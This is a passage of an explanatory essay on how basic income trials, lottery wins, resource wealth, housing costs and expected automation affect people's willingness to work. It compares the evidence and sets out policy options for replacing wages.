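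The drop in work grew over time and seemed to shrink again as the payments neared their end, when recipients searched harder for jobs. The growth could mean that people gradually lose touch with work when the money keeps coming, or that they adjust slowly, as their jobs end and they take longer to find the next one. The payments lengthened the average spell without a job by 0.8 months, from 7.8 months in the control group.

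Smaller American pilots seem at first to contradict these results. Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, report in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) that American cities and charities ran at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of recipients with a job by 0.8 percentage points.

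That average gives a tiny pilot the same weight as a large one. Half of the thirty pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. In a simple comparison of 151 recipients with 175 other people, where about half have jobs, chance can easily produce an 11-point gap in employment in either direction. The published effects range from −19 to +20 points. The pilots also lost touch with 37% of their participants on average, and some counted unpaid carers as employed.

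In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. This average is the better guide, but it doesn't independently confirm what Vivalt and colleagues found, because the trial they studied is one of the four. Another of the four, in Los Angeles, had 3,202 recipients but lost 55% of its original sample.

A German trial found no withdrawal from work. From 2021, a charity paid €1,200 a month for three years to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes. The payments raised their incomes by between 46% and 110%. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people.

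*Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same team's labour-market results. Recipients were as likely as the control group to have a job. Slightly more of them enrolled in training or education. Slightly more also worked part-time, but that difference was not statistically significant. According to the broadcaster DW, recipients kept working about 40 hours a week. With only 107 recipients, a fall in employment of a few percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. The German result is therefore compatible with a response as large as the American one, but not with a mass exit from work.

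### Payments that shrink as people earn

The first large experiments were four tests of a negative income tax that the US government ran between 1968 and 1980. A family with no earnings received a guaranteed sum, and the payment shrank as the family earned more. The shrinking payment added a substitution effect to the income effect of the guaranteed sum.

In the worked example, a person who earns $10 an hour and receives $400 a week regardless of her earnings works 30 hours. If the government instead reduces the $400 by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, she keeps only $5 for each hour of work and works 10 hours. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from reducing the payment as she earns.

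Philip Robins compared the four experiments in 1985 and found that husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and young people by about four. These cuts were larger than in most of the recent trials, but no group stopped working in large numbers.

The experiments had serious flaws. In an earlier version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues list uneven dropout, misreported income and errors in how the organisers assigned families. Misreporting probably made the drop in work look too large, since payments shrank as earnings rose and families therefore had good reason to under-report what they earned. Second earners have also changed since the 1970s, when fewer wives had careers and more of them could leave a job without much harm to their prospects.

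### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how long the money lasts. In textbook theory, a person who receives $1,000 a month for three years should treat it as a small addition to her lifetime income. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that she would save about 90% of it and spend only about $95 a month more during the trial. She would then barely change her hours. But recipients used nearly all of the money as it came, either to buy goods or to take time off. The results of the American trial and the lottery studies are much more alike when one measures the response against what people spend in a year rather than everything they will ever receive. German recipients saved about a third of their payments, which may be one reason they kept working.

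Richer people also cut back more on work. For each $100 won, American households in the top quarter by income reduced their annual earnings by $3.10, compared with $1.30 in the bottom quarter. In the three-year trial, the response also seemed stronger among people above the poverty line. Nearly all cash trials enrol people on low incomes, so they may understate how much less accountants or programmers would work if they received a basic income.

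The results also depend on who had a job at the start. Only 58% of participants in the American trial were employed when it began, and some of the others could respond by waiting longer to take a job. The German trial excluded people on long-term unemployment benefits.

The estimated effect on employment also depends on the data source. In surveys, recipients of the American payments were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job than the control group. The gap was 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, which miss self-employment and most gig work. The main estimate of 4.1 points combines the two sources. Nearly all the small pilots relied on surveys alone.

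None of this explains why Swedes respond less than Americans. Golosov and colleagues find that the gap remains when they use comparable measures of prizes and earnings. High Swedish taxes should make the Swedish response larger, because a Swede who earns 100 kronor less before tax gives up less spending than an American whose pre-tax earnings fall by the same amount. Golosov and colleagues conclude that economists should not use one country's estimate to predict behaviour in another.

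### How far would wages have to fall?

The estimates can be applied to the worked example. Suppose a person gives up m dollars of earnings for each dollar of other income. If she would work 50 hours without that income, she works 50 − m × N / w hours with it. In the table, she again receives 400 a week. The value of 0.10 for Sweden is a rough midpoint of the estimates for winners of different ages.

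| Response (m) | Hours at a wage of 20 | At 10 | At 4 | Wage at which she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (US lotteries) | 40 | 30 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.28 (US three-year trial, households) | 44 | 39 | 22 | 2.24 |
| 0.10 (Swedish lotteries) | 48 | 46 | 40 | 0.80 |

At a wage of 20, the three rows differ by eight hours, and the person still works full-time in all of them. At a wage of 4, the rows differ so much that they imply very different societies. The disagreement between the studies looks minor in today's economy, but it would matter a great deal if automation cut wages sharply and people had a decent income from other sources.

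None of the studies covered conditions close to those in the column for a wage of 4. The payments in the American trial were worth roughly a dozen hours' pay a week at the control group's wage, while 400 a week at a wage of 4 is worth 100 hours' pay. The table is calculated on the assumption that the response stays in proportion. Cesarini and colleagues found little sign that large prizes had disproportionate effects, which gives the assumption some support, but their winners could go back to a job at the old wage whenever they liked.

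In real jobs, a sudden stop is more likely than the smooth decline in hours shown in the table. Few employers will hire someone for eight hours a week, and a commute costs the same for a short day as for a long one. In the American trial, most of the drop in hours came from people who had no job rather than from people who worked shorter weeks. As wages fell, many people might keep working full-time for a while and then quit altogether.

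### When everyone gets the money

A trial pays a few people for a few years. When some hundreds of people across ten counties work an hour less, employers in Dallas don't have to raise wages, and the recipients still live among neighbours who work. A permanent payment to everyone could change both wages and habits, which might make the reduction in hours smaller or larger.

If everyone worked less, scarcer labour would raise wages, as in Bond and Kremens's model. Suppose the person in the first example earns 10 an hour, receives 400 without working for it, and works 30 hours. If other people's shorter hours push her wage up to 12.50, her hours go back up to 34. Wages rise this way only if employers have to compete for workers. If a machine can do the job for 10 an hour, employers will buy the machine instead of paying her 12.50.

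Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people worked less, while shops and restaurants hired more staff because customers had more money to spend.

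The Alaskan evidence is valuable because the dividend is universal and has no end date, but the payment is small. It was $1,606 in 2019, compared with $12,000 a year in the three-year trial. If each dollar reduced earnings by 28 cents, a resident would earn about $450 a year less, which would be hard to detect in a state whose economy also rises and falls with the price of oil. The explanation also depends on people spending the dividend on things that take human labour to provide. An Alaskan who takes her family out to dinner creates work for a cook, but in a heavily automated economy more of her dividend would go to the owners of machines.

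From the end of 2010, Iran's government paid nearly every household a monthly sum worth about 29% of the median household's income, after cutting subsidies on fuel and bread. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018), in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, found no fall in hours or in the share of people working. The real gain in income was smaller than the payments, however, because the subsidy cuts raised prices, and inflation soon eroded the payments' value.

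Habits are harder to study, since they change slowly and everyone in a place shares them. The best evidence comes from Dauphin, a small town in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where every resident could claim a guaranteed income between 1975 and 1978. In *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner compared Dauphin's residents with people elsewhere in the province. Labour market participation fell by about 11 percentage points in Dauphin, while employment fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four large American pilots. They also compared the town with scattered families who received the same offer, and attributed about 30% of the drop to living in a place where everyone was eligible.

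If that is right, a trial of isolated individuals could miss nearly a third of the response. But Dauphin's payments shrank by 50 cents for each dollar a family earned, so the total drop in work there is weak evidence of how people would respond to an unconditional payment. Dauphin was also a single farming town, so other events there in those years could have affected the result.

### Countries that live off their resources

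A few countries have drawn much of their income from natural resources for decades. They come closer than any experiment to showing how a whole society responds to income it did not have to work for, but none of them isolates the effect of that income from other influences.

People cite Nauru as a warning about income without work. The Pacific island, with a population of around 10,000, became independent in 1968 and took over its phosphate mines. For a time its income per person was among the highest in the world. The government charged no income tax and employed most Nauruans who worked, while labourers from other islands and from China dug the phosphate. By the 1990s the deposits were running out, and the trust fund meant to replace them had lost most of its value in bad investments. One estimate put unemployment at 90% in 2004.

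The island had no employers left, so that figure does not reflect a preference for staying at home. Nauru shows how badly a population can fare when the income it lives on vanishes. While that income lasted, young people had little reason to learn a trade. But a small, remote island has few industries, so Nauru cannot show how much people would have worked if other jobs had existed.

The Gulf monarchies are a better comparison, because their oil and gas income has lasted. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work in construction, shops and homes. Citizens are somewhat like people who own the machines, yet many of them have jobs. In Kuwait, roughly four in five employed citizens work for the state.

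Gulf citizens work because governments hand out much of the oil money as salaries. Kuwaitis who stay at home give up secure, well-paid government jobs with short hours, so they still have an incentive to hold a job, though perhaps not to work hard at it. They have very little incentive to take a private job at the wage a migrant would accept. The Gulf therefore provides strong evidence that people with a better alternative avoid low-paid work, but almost no evidence about what they would do if they received a monthly payment without having to hold a job.

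Oil income alone doesn't determine how many people work. Saudi Arabia had oil income throughout the period from 2017 to the early 2020s, yet the share of women with a job or looking for one roughly doubled, to about 35%, after the government lifted restrictions on women and pressed firms to hire citizens.

Norway handles its oil and gas money differently. Its state-owned fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or roughly $350,000 per resident. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year through the ordinary budget. About 77% of working-age Norwegians have a job, well above the average for rich countries, but they work only around 1,400 hours a year, compared with 1,800 in the United States. One would expect this of rich people who still live on their wages. Danes and Germans work similar hours without an oil fund, so the fund may have little to do with Norway's short hours.

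Norway provides little evidence about the effects of unearned income, because Norwegians cannot draw on the fund by staying at home. If the government paid out the 3% in cash, each resident would receive about $10,000 a year, nearly as much as the recipients in Texas and Illinois, and the payments would have no end date.

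## Do people give up when work no longer leads to wealth?

Unlike a lottery winner, a renter who expects never to own a home usually can't afford to work less, because she still lives on her wages. But she may see little point in earning more than she needs. This is the weak form of the claim, in which work pays but never lets people buy assets. Housing is the closest thing to a test of it, since a home is the largest asset most families ever buy. The median American house cost 3.57 times the median household income in 1984 and 5.81 times in 2022, according to *The housing crisis is also a crisis of hopelessness* (Ma, 2025).

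### When saving cannot catch up

Suppose a renter needs a $60,000 deposit, her savings earn no interest, and she puts away the same amount every year. The time she needs depends on how fast the deposit rises with house prices:

| Saved each year | Deposit stays at $60,000 | Deposit rises 3% a year | Deposit rises 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 20 years | Never | Never |
| $6,000 | 10 years | 16 years | Never |
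| $6,600 | 9 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| $9,000 | 7 years | 9 years | 10 years |

If the required deposit grows 4% a year, a renter who saves $6,000 a year never reaches it, but one who saves $6,600 gets there in 20 years. A few extra shifts a month are therefore worth a great deal to the first renter, because they could let her reach the deposit. A renter who saves $3,000 a year would still fall short with the same extra shifts, so she has less reason to take them or to save the pay.

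Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo (2025), in *"Giving Up"*, put similar reasoning into a life-cycle model, which simulates a household's decisions, from youth to old age, about how much to spend, how hard to work and how much risk to take with its savings. They chose the model's settings to match American data. As a simulated household's chance of owning a home falls, it spends more relative to its wealth, works less and makes riskier investments.

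The taste for risk follows from the same arithmetic. A renter with $20,000 might buy an asset that has a one-in-four chance of tripling in value and otherwise becomes worthless. She loses $5,000 on average, but the bet gives her a chance to afford a house deposit, which careful saving does not. Welfare programmes also limit how poor she can become if she loses.

The model projects that people born in the 1990s will reach retirement with a homeownership rate about 9.6 percentage points below that of their parents' generation. Moneywise's *What happens when young Americans give up on owning a home* reports that 15% of them may have given up on buying by age 30. Two renters who start with similar wealth can end up with very different amounts if one gives up on buying, because she has almost no savings for much of her life.

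These are projections, and the fall in effort comes partly from the modeling assumptions. If simulated people work to buy a house, they will work less once a house is out of reach. Finding out whether real people do the same requires data on how they behave.

### What renters do

Lee and Yoo compared renters with homeowners who had similar wealth. Ma gives the figures on effort, and DL News' *Young people are so poor that they’re forced to invest in crypto* gives those on spending and investment:

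| | In the model, as the chance of owning falls | In the data, for renters with less than $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Effort falls | 4–6% report low effort, about twice the rate among owners |
| Spending | Rises relative to wealth | About 10% more on credit cards than owners with the same wealth |
| Investment | Becomes riskier | More likely to hold cryptocurrency, above all those with $50,000–$300,000 |

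*Gen Z is defiantly ‘giving up’ on ever owning a home* (Lake, 2025) describes survey questions about how important people think it is to always give their best effort at work. These questions measure attitudes toward effort and do not record hours, output or pay.

The gap is also small. If owners report low effort at half the renters' rate, the difference is two or three in every hundred renters. About 27% of American adults rented in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026). Even if lost hope caused the whole gap, it would explain low effort in fewer than one adult in a hundred. The true number could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit to slacking, but the survey contains no evidence of a mass withdrawal of effort.

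The group below the $300,000 cut-off includes both renters who have no chance of buying a home and renters who could buy one next year, so the cut-off doesn't mark the point where people lose hope of buying. The typical American renter had a net worth of about $10,000 in 2022, while one with $200,000 could put down a deposit in most of the country.

The evidence on spending is mixed as well. *Recent Trends in Renter Financial Security and Homebuying Intentions* (Akana, Drayton and Lambie-Hanson, 2026) found that two-thirds of renters had cut back on spending, 6.4 percentage points more than a year earlier. The Philadelphia Fed, which published the survey, reports that the share of renters who planned to take out a mortgage within six months fell from around 15% to 6.4% over the same year. Renters who postpone buying have not necessarily given up. If many had, spending should have risen, but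 these renters were spending less.

In Chinese cities, people saved more when house prices rose. Waxman, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Tightening Belts to Buy a Home*, used card transactions from 2011 to 2013 and found that a 10% rise in house prices cut other spending by 9%. They attribute this to the appeal of housing as an investment and tight limits on borrowing. Saving more also fits the table of deposits, for people who can still catch up. Some young Americans still make sacrifices for a home too. According to Burleigh (2026), in *Over a quarter of Gen Z say they’d choose their dream home*, more than a quarter of Generation Z would choose their dream home over their dream job, and some are moving back in with their parents to save for one.

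### Which comes first, low effort or low wealth?

People who dislike hard work tend to earn less, save less and rent for longer. That alone would make renters put in less effort than owners on average, even if none of them had lost hope. Lee and Yoo point out that renters with more than $300,000, who could plausibly buy, report about as much effort as owners. But people who work hard are also more likely to accumulate $300,000, so this comparison cannot show whether renters work less because they have lost hope or because they already disliked hard work.

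Comparing renters and owners with equal wealth helps only a little. Banks prefer to lend to people with steady jobs, so owners are more likely to have had steady jobs before they bought. Owners with a mortgage also risk losing the house if they lose their job, which gives them a reason to work hard that is unrelated to hope.

The better evidence comes from local house prices, which no single renter can influence. Newser's *The Cost of Giving Up on Home Ownership* (2025) reports that Lee and Yoo studied card and income data on more than 500,000 Americans. Where prices rose, higher-income renters who still had a path to ownership cut their discretionary spending, while those who seemed to have given up spent more on their cards. Laziness cannot explain why the two groups' spending moved in opposite directions. Rising local prices for other things might explain some of the extra spending, and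 the sociologist Stefanie DeLuca objects that the money could be going to children or to relatives in trouble. The study measured spending, not work, so the claim about effort still rests on the survey and the model.

A natural experiment in Argentina comes closer to testing whether ownership changes how people work. Families occupied land on the edge of Buenos Aires in 1981, and the government later tried to buy it for them. Some of the legal owners accepted compensation and others went to court, so some families received titles and their neighbours did not, regardless of how hard they worked. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) found that families with titles improved their houses and kept their children in school longer, but adults' earnings did not clearly differ between the two groups. If the result carries over, owning property affects long-term investment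 more than it affects how much people work.

### Helping people near the line

If extra savings matter most near the threshold, outside help does too. At 4% growth, a one-off $10,000 grant would let the renter who saves $6,000 a year reach her deposit in 23 years. The renter who saves $3,000 a year would need a grant of about $58,000 to reach hers, nearly the entire deposit.

Lee and Yoo therefore propose a subsidy to lift as many young renters as possible over the threshold. In their model, it raises well-being 3.2 times as much as an equal payment to everyone, and 10.3 times as much as a payment to the poorest tenth by wealth. The second figure is surprising because an extra dollar usually helps the poorest people most. It makes sense only if people who cross the threshold work and save more for decades, the part of the model with the weakest support.

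In *Americans giving up on homeownership*, the housing analyst Kevin Erdmann (2025) reports that the subsidy would raise homeownership by 3.4%. He thinks Lee and Yoo have misread the cause of the decline. Between 2006 and 2016, homeownership fell by more than 5% even though the mortgage payment on a median home dropped from 32% of median income to 19%. Erdmann blames the much stricter lending rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The timing of that decline is hard to explain by prices alone, though prices may matter more for the decline since 2022.

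The dispute affects how far the housing evidence applies to automation. Better pay would have done little for a family that could already afford the payments but couldn't get a loan. Supply is another obstacle. The United States needs two million more homes, according to an estimate by Moody's economist Cristian deRitis, quoted in The Independent. Unless builders supply them, subsidised buyers will mostly outbid other people, some of whom will then fall below the threshold.

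### Leaving school early

People can also give up by dropping out of school, which has greater consequences than skipping a few shifts. Kearney and Levine (2016) suggest in *Income Inequality, Social Mobility, and the Decision to Drop-Out of High School* that poor teenagers in unequal places see less reward in education because middle-class life looks out of reach.

In Louisiana, Mississippi, Georgia and the District of Columbia, where inequality is high, a quarter or more of boys fail to finish high school within four years. In Vermont, Wisconsin, North Dakota and Nebraska, where it is low, only about 10% do, according to Brookings' *Giving up on high school*. These places also differ in poverty, school quality and many other ways, so the raw gap greatly overstates the possible effect of inequality. Kearney and Levine compare low-income boys across areas and test for other explanations.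 PHENND's *Income Inequality, Social Mobility, and the Decision to Drop Out* (2016) summarises their result as a dropout rate "more than 4 percent higher" where the income gap is large. If that means percentage points, about one more boy in 25 drops out in those areas.

A field experiment in the Dominican Republic tested whether boys' beliefs about future earnings affect how long they stay in school. Robert Jensen (2010) found that eighth-grade boys greatly underestimated how much more they would earn by finishing school. At randomly chosen schools, he told them the actual figures, and over the next four years those boys completed 0.20 to 0.35 more years of schooling than the others. So teenagers respond to the reward they expect, although the poorest boys barely responded, probably because their families couldn't afford to keep them in school.

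The kind of inequality matters too. Kearney and Levine's result concerns the gap between the bottom and the middle of the income distribution. That gap would not widen if automation made a few owners enormously rich and left everyone else's relative position unchanged. It might even narrow if automation eliminated many middle-income jobs, though the prospect of fewer such jobs would be unlikely to encourage a teenager.

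### Pay that looks unfair

People may also work less hard because they think they are being cheated. Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani tested this in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018). They hired 378 workers in the Indian state of Odisha for a month of simple manufacturing work and divided them into teams of three. In some teams, chosen at random, all three received the same daily wage. In the others, each worker's wage depended on how productive they had been at the start.

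The study compared workers who earned the same amount but whose teammates earned different amounts. Unequal pay cut attendance by 18 percentage points and output by 0.45 standard deviations. Workers lost a day's pay whenever they stayed at home, so they were giving up roughly 9% of their earnings to avoid working in a team with unequal pay. The effect disappeared when workers could easily see that a better-paid colleague produced more.

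*Inequality at Work* (2012), by David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez, studied a milder version of the same resentment. A newspaper had put the salaries of California's public employees online, and the researchers emailed a random selection of University of California staff about the website. Those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they intended to look for another job. Those who earned more were no happier than before. The study did not measure how hard anyone worked.

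Both studies are about pay gaps between colleagues. An office worker may feel insulted when a colleague earns 5% more and never think about the shareholder who earns a thousand times as much. Concentrated ownership would therefore damage morale in this way only if workers saw the owners' gains as taken from them. The Indian result suggests that the reason for a gap matters more than its size, and workers may consider owning the machine a worse reason for a higher income than making more bags.

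### When inequality makes people try harder

Inequality can also raise effort, because it increases the reward for getting ahead. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that a firm can motivate its staff by having them compete for a promotion that comes with a large raise. Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno (1990) found that in American professional golf, an extra $100,000 of prize money improved players' scores by about 1.1 strokes over a four-round tournament.

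Using data on ten rich countries from 1963 to 1998, Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park (2005) found that people worked longer hours where inequality was higher. They attribute this to a wish to keep up with the spending of the rich, which would affect even people who have no hope of becoming rich.

A bigger reward gives people more reason to work only if working improves their chance of getting it. Suppose a year of study raises a student's chance of getting a good job by 5 percentage points, and the job is worth $200,000 more over a career than the alternative. The year is then worth $10,000 to her. If the job's advantage doubles to $400,000 but so many people compete for it that a year of study adds only 2 points, the year is worth $8,000, and she has less reason to study than before.

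Corak (2016), in *Income Inequality, Social Mobility, and the Decision to Drop Out*, makes the same point in his comments on Kearney and Levine's paper. A higher return to education gives students a reason to stay in school, while disenchantment about their own chances pushes them to drop out. Kearney and Levine found that disenchantment was the stronger force among poor boys, but this does not show that it would also be stronger among the children of professionals.

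The weak form of the claim is most worrying when work no longer leads to wealth. L Rudolf L fears a society in which fortunes are larger than ever but work no longer gives anyone a chance of gaining one. Past inequality mostly left some link between effort and success, so evidence that it made people try harder is little reason to expect the same in a society without that link.

### Training for a job that may vanish

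The expectation of automation could discourage people before they lose any work or pay to it. Suppose a degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages and then adds $20,000 a year to a graduate's pay. If there is a 5% chance each year that machines will eliminate the extra pay, it lasts 20 years on average and totals $400,000. If the chance is 25%, it lasts an average of four years and totals $80,000, which is less than the degree cost.

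That calculation leaves out the jobs that school-leavers could take instead of studying. If automation removes those jobs too, students give up less by staying in education. Industrial robots seem to have had this effect. Giuseppe Di Giacomo and Benjamin Lerch found that more people enrolled in college, especially community college, in American areas more exposed to robots between 1993 and 2007.

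In the Harvard Youth Poll of autumn 2025, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. The payroll figures described earlier give them some reason to worry, and so does a study of about 285,000 American firms. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) found that firms adopting AI began to employ fewer juniors than other firms did, mainly because they hired fewer, while the number of senior staff hardly changed. A degree is worth less when there are fewer first jobs for graduates.

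Ford predicted that young people would avoid degrees and crowd into trades. So far, many are choosing trades, but college enrolment as a whole is not shrinking. Public two-year colleges with a vocational focus had about a fifth more students in spring 2025 than in 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from American colleges, reported that the number of undergraduates studying computer science at four-year colleges fell by about 8% in autumn 2025. Total college enrolment rose by about 1% that year.

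AI is only one possible cause of the decline in computer science enrollment. Technology firms had cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and several universities had opened separate AI degrees that attracted students who would once have studied computing. The number of new computer science students at American research universities also fell by about half between 2000 and 2007, after the dot-com crash, when AI could not yet write code. Students moved to other subjects then, and most seem to be doing the same now.

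A forecast of automation can be enough to put people off a career, as happened in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better than people. In a Canadian survey published in 2019, one in six medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. Yet American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Students who believed the forecast gave up a career that would have paid well for at least a decade, so expecting automation can harm people even when it comes late. Today's students have much better evidence that AI can do skilled work, but they face the same uncertainty about when employers will stop needing them.

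No study has yet isolated AI's effect on people's decisions about training. An experiment like Jensen's could measure it by giving randomly chosen students different forecasts for their field and tracking what they study. For now, the figures are better evidence that students are switching subjects than that they are giving up on education.

### Lying flat

The best-known case of a generation supposedly giving up comes from China. In April 2021, Luo Huazhong, a former factory worker, posted an essay online that praised doing as little work as possible. Young people adopted his phrase for this, *tang ping* ("lying flat"), to protest long hours and unaffordable homes.

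Surveys suggest that many people in China have stopped believing that hard work is rewarded. Scott Rozelle, Martin Whyte and Michael Alisky asked people there whether effort is always rewarded in their country. More than 60% agreed in 2004, 2009 and 2014, but only 28% did in 2023.

Working hours in China rose even among people who had stopped believing that work would be rewarded. China's statistics bureau put the average week of employees in businesses at 49 hours in 2023, up from around 46 in the late 2010s. Long hours may partly reflect employers' demands in a weak job market, where anyone who refuses is easy to replace.

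The average covers only people with jobs, so it would miss anyone who had dropped out. The economist Zhang Dandan estimated that in March 2023 about 16 million young people outside education were lying flat at home or living off their parents. That is about one in six of the 96 million city dwellers aged 16 to 24. Counting them all as unemployed would have raised the youth unemployment rate from 19.7% to 46.5%. Even by the official count, about one in five young people in the labour force couldn't find work, so many of the 16 million had probably given up on finding a job rather than stopped wanting one.

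Young Chinese have also changed what they compete for. Registrations for the national postgraduate entrance exam fell from 4.7 million in 2023 to 3.9 million in 2025. Over the same period, applications for the civil service exam, which leads to jobs with modest pay and near-total security, rose to a record 3.4 million.

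## What could replace wages, and what would that do to the incentive to work?

When someone stops working, the economy loses only what that person would have produced. This is economists' main reply to the fear that automation will break the incentive to work. If machines make an hour of human work nearly worthless, production hardly falls when nobody does it.

The earlier worked example shows how strong this reply is and when it fails. Take 12 units of capital, one unit of labour and σ at 0.5:

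| Work that people stop doing | Output lost with two-thirds of tasks automated | Output lost with every task automated |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 8% | 1% |
| Half | 43% | 4% |
| All | 100% | 8% |

If everyone quit working under full automation, output would fall by 8%. With two-thirds of tasks automated, production still depends on people for the rest, so losing half of their work would reduce output by 43%. The reply is therefore sound under full automation but dangerous for a government that relies on it too early. A country that stopped training nurses because it expected robots to replace them would need years to recover if the robots came late.

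Lost output also overstates the harm, because people who quit gain free time. Suppose an hour of work produces $20 and the worker keeps $12 after tax. If she values her free time at $13 an hour, she quits, and society gives up $20 of goods for $13 of leisure, a loss of $7. If the hour produces only $2 and the tax rate is the same, she keeps $1.20. She quits only if her free time is worth at least that much to her, so the loss cannot exceed 80 cents.

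### Who should stop first?

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) work out when a person should stop working, based on her wage, her other income and what she needs to survive. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who has 100 hours a week to divide between work and leisure, needs $200 a week to live. If she has $400 of other income, she is best off stopping work once her wage falls below $2 an hour. If she has only $100, she must keep working even then, and below $1 an hour she cannot survive even by working all 100 hours.

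Korinek and Juelfs imagine a planner for a whole society who knows what everyone can produce and cares equally about everyone's well-being. The planner gives everybody the same amount to spend and assigns more work to those who produce more. As machines make society richer, the least productive workers stop working first, because society loses the least output for each hour they take off.

In the same example, leaving out the cost of survival, a person should stop working once everyone can spend 100 times as much per week as that person produces in an hour. Someone who produces $5 an hour should stop when weekly spending reaches $500 a person, and someone who produces $100 an hour should stop when it reaches $10,000. Many welfare systems do the reverse, making people with poor earning prospects work in return for benefits.

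No government could carry out this plan directly, because a surgeon who could spend no more than a neighbour who never worked would have little financial reason to operate. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that the plan ignores incentives. It is useful for judging which work is worth keeping, but the people who do that work would still need to be paid for it.

### What a job provides besides pay

Some people would lose more than their wages if they stopped working. Korinek and Juelfs add the value of structure, purpose and companionship to their model, and find that people who enjoy their work enough should continue even when it produces nothing. They cite a Gallup survey in which about 85% of employees worldwide did not feel engaged at work, and infer that most of these people would give up their jobs in exchange for less than their full wage. That inference is shaky, because someone can be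 bored by the work and still depend on the routine and the colleagues.

A review by the sociologist Jennie Brand links job loss to worse mental and physical health, family breakdown and poorer schooling for the workers' children. Retirement, by contrast, makes people happier on average. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that much of the harm comes from how society treats people without jobs, and could fade if not working became normal. The comparison with retirement is encouraging but incomplete, because retired people, unlike a 25-year-old who has never had a job, usually have a pension and decades of work behind them.

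People who stop working also lose the power to strike, and governments lose a reason to look after them. The planner in the model shares out the machines' output because Korinek and Juelfs assume it wants to. A real population that gave up work would have to secure its share through politics.

### How much income would need replacing?

The cost of replacing lost wages depends heavily on economic growth. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates how large a transfer workers as a group would need after ten years to match the income they would have had without AI. It assumes that, without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and labour would keep receiving 60% of output.

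| Scenario | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few tasks | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the last scenario, average labour income before the transfer would be almost the same as today, because labour would receive a small share of an economy 2.6 times as large. The transfer would make up for the raises people had missed.

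The cost stays low only if the expected growth happens. If the labour share fell to 22.9%, the transfer would have to be 37% of GDP if growth stayed at 2%, and 22% if growth rose to 5%. The target is also modest, because with 10% growth workers would end up with 28% of GDP even after the transfer, and owners would still pull far ahead. As Marginal Revolution acknowledges, an average also doesn't show the people who lose everything.

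### Paying people with or without a job

Governments could replace wages in several ways, which differ in what they do to effort, ownership and public revenue:

| Policy | Effort | Ownership | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | People can afford to work less | Changes only if people save the money | Very expensive at first |
| Wage subsidy | Working pays more | Little change | Costs more as wages fall |
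| Guaranteed job | People must turn up to be paid | Little change | Costs wages and supervision, minus the value of the work |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends act like a basic income | The state owns more | Costs money first and earns it later |
| Shares for everyone | Dividends act like a basic income | Households own more, unless they sell | Costs money at the start |
| Tax on AI use | May slow the replacement of workers | Little direct change | Small while AI sales are small |
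| Tax on robots or computers | May slow the replacement of workers | Little direct change | Shrinks if investment falls |
| Tax on capital | Little direct effect, but wages may fall if investment does | Spreads if the state shares out the proceeds | Large, if owners cannot move or hide their wealth |

Korinek and Juelfs favour a basic income once wages can no longer support people. Those who enjoy their jobs can keep them, and those who worked only for the money can stop. The cash trials suggest that a modest payment would probably reduce work somewhat without causing a mass exit.

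In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have taken nearly all of the federal government's revenue. Korinek and Juelfs therefore suggest starting small and tying the payment to the share of national income that does not go to labour. A payment of $100 a month would grow to $350 if output doubled and that share rose from 40% to 70%.

They also expect a basic income to improve the jobs that remain. People who can afford to turn down a bad job make labour scarcer, so employers have to offer better pay or conditions. This works only while employers can't replace those workers with cheaper machines.

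Wage subsidies, such as the US Earned Income Tax Credit, add to what low-paid people earn. They preserve the incentive to work even when the work is worth very little, which eventually becomes a drawback. Suppose an hour of work produces $2 and the government adds $10. A worker who values her free time at $6 an hour will take the job, and society will give up $6 of leisure for $2 of goods. The government could make her better off by giving her the $10 without requiring her to work.

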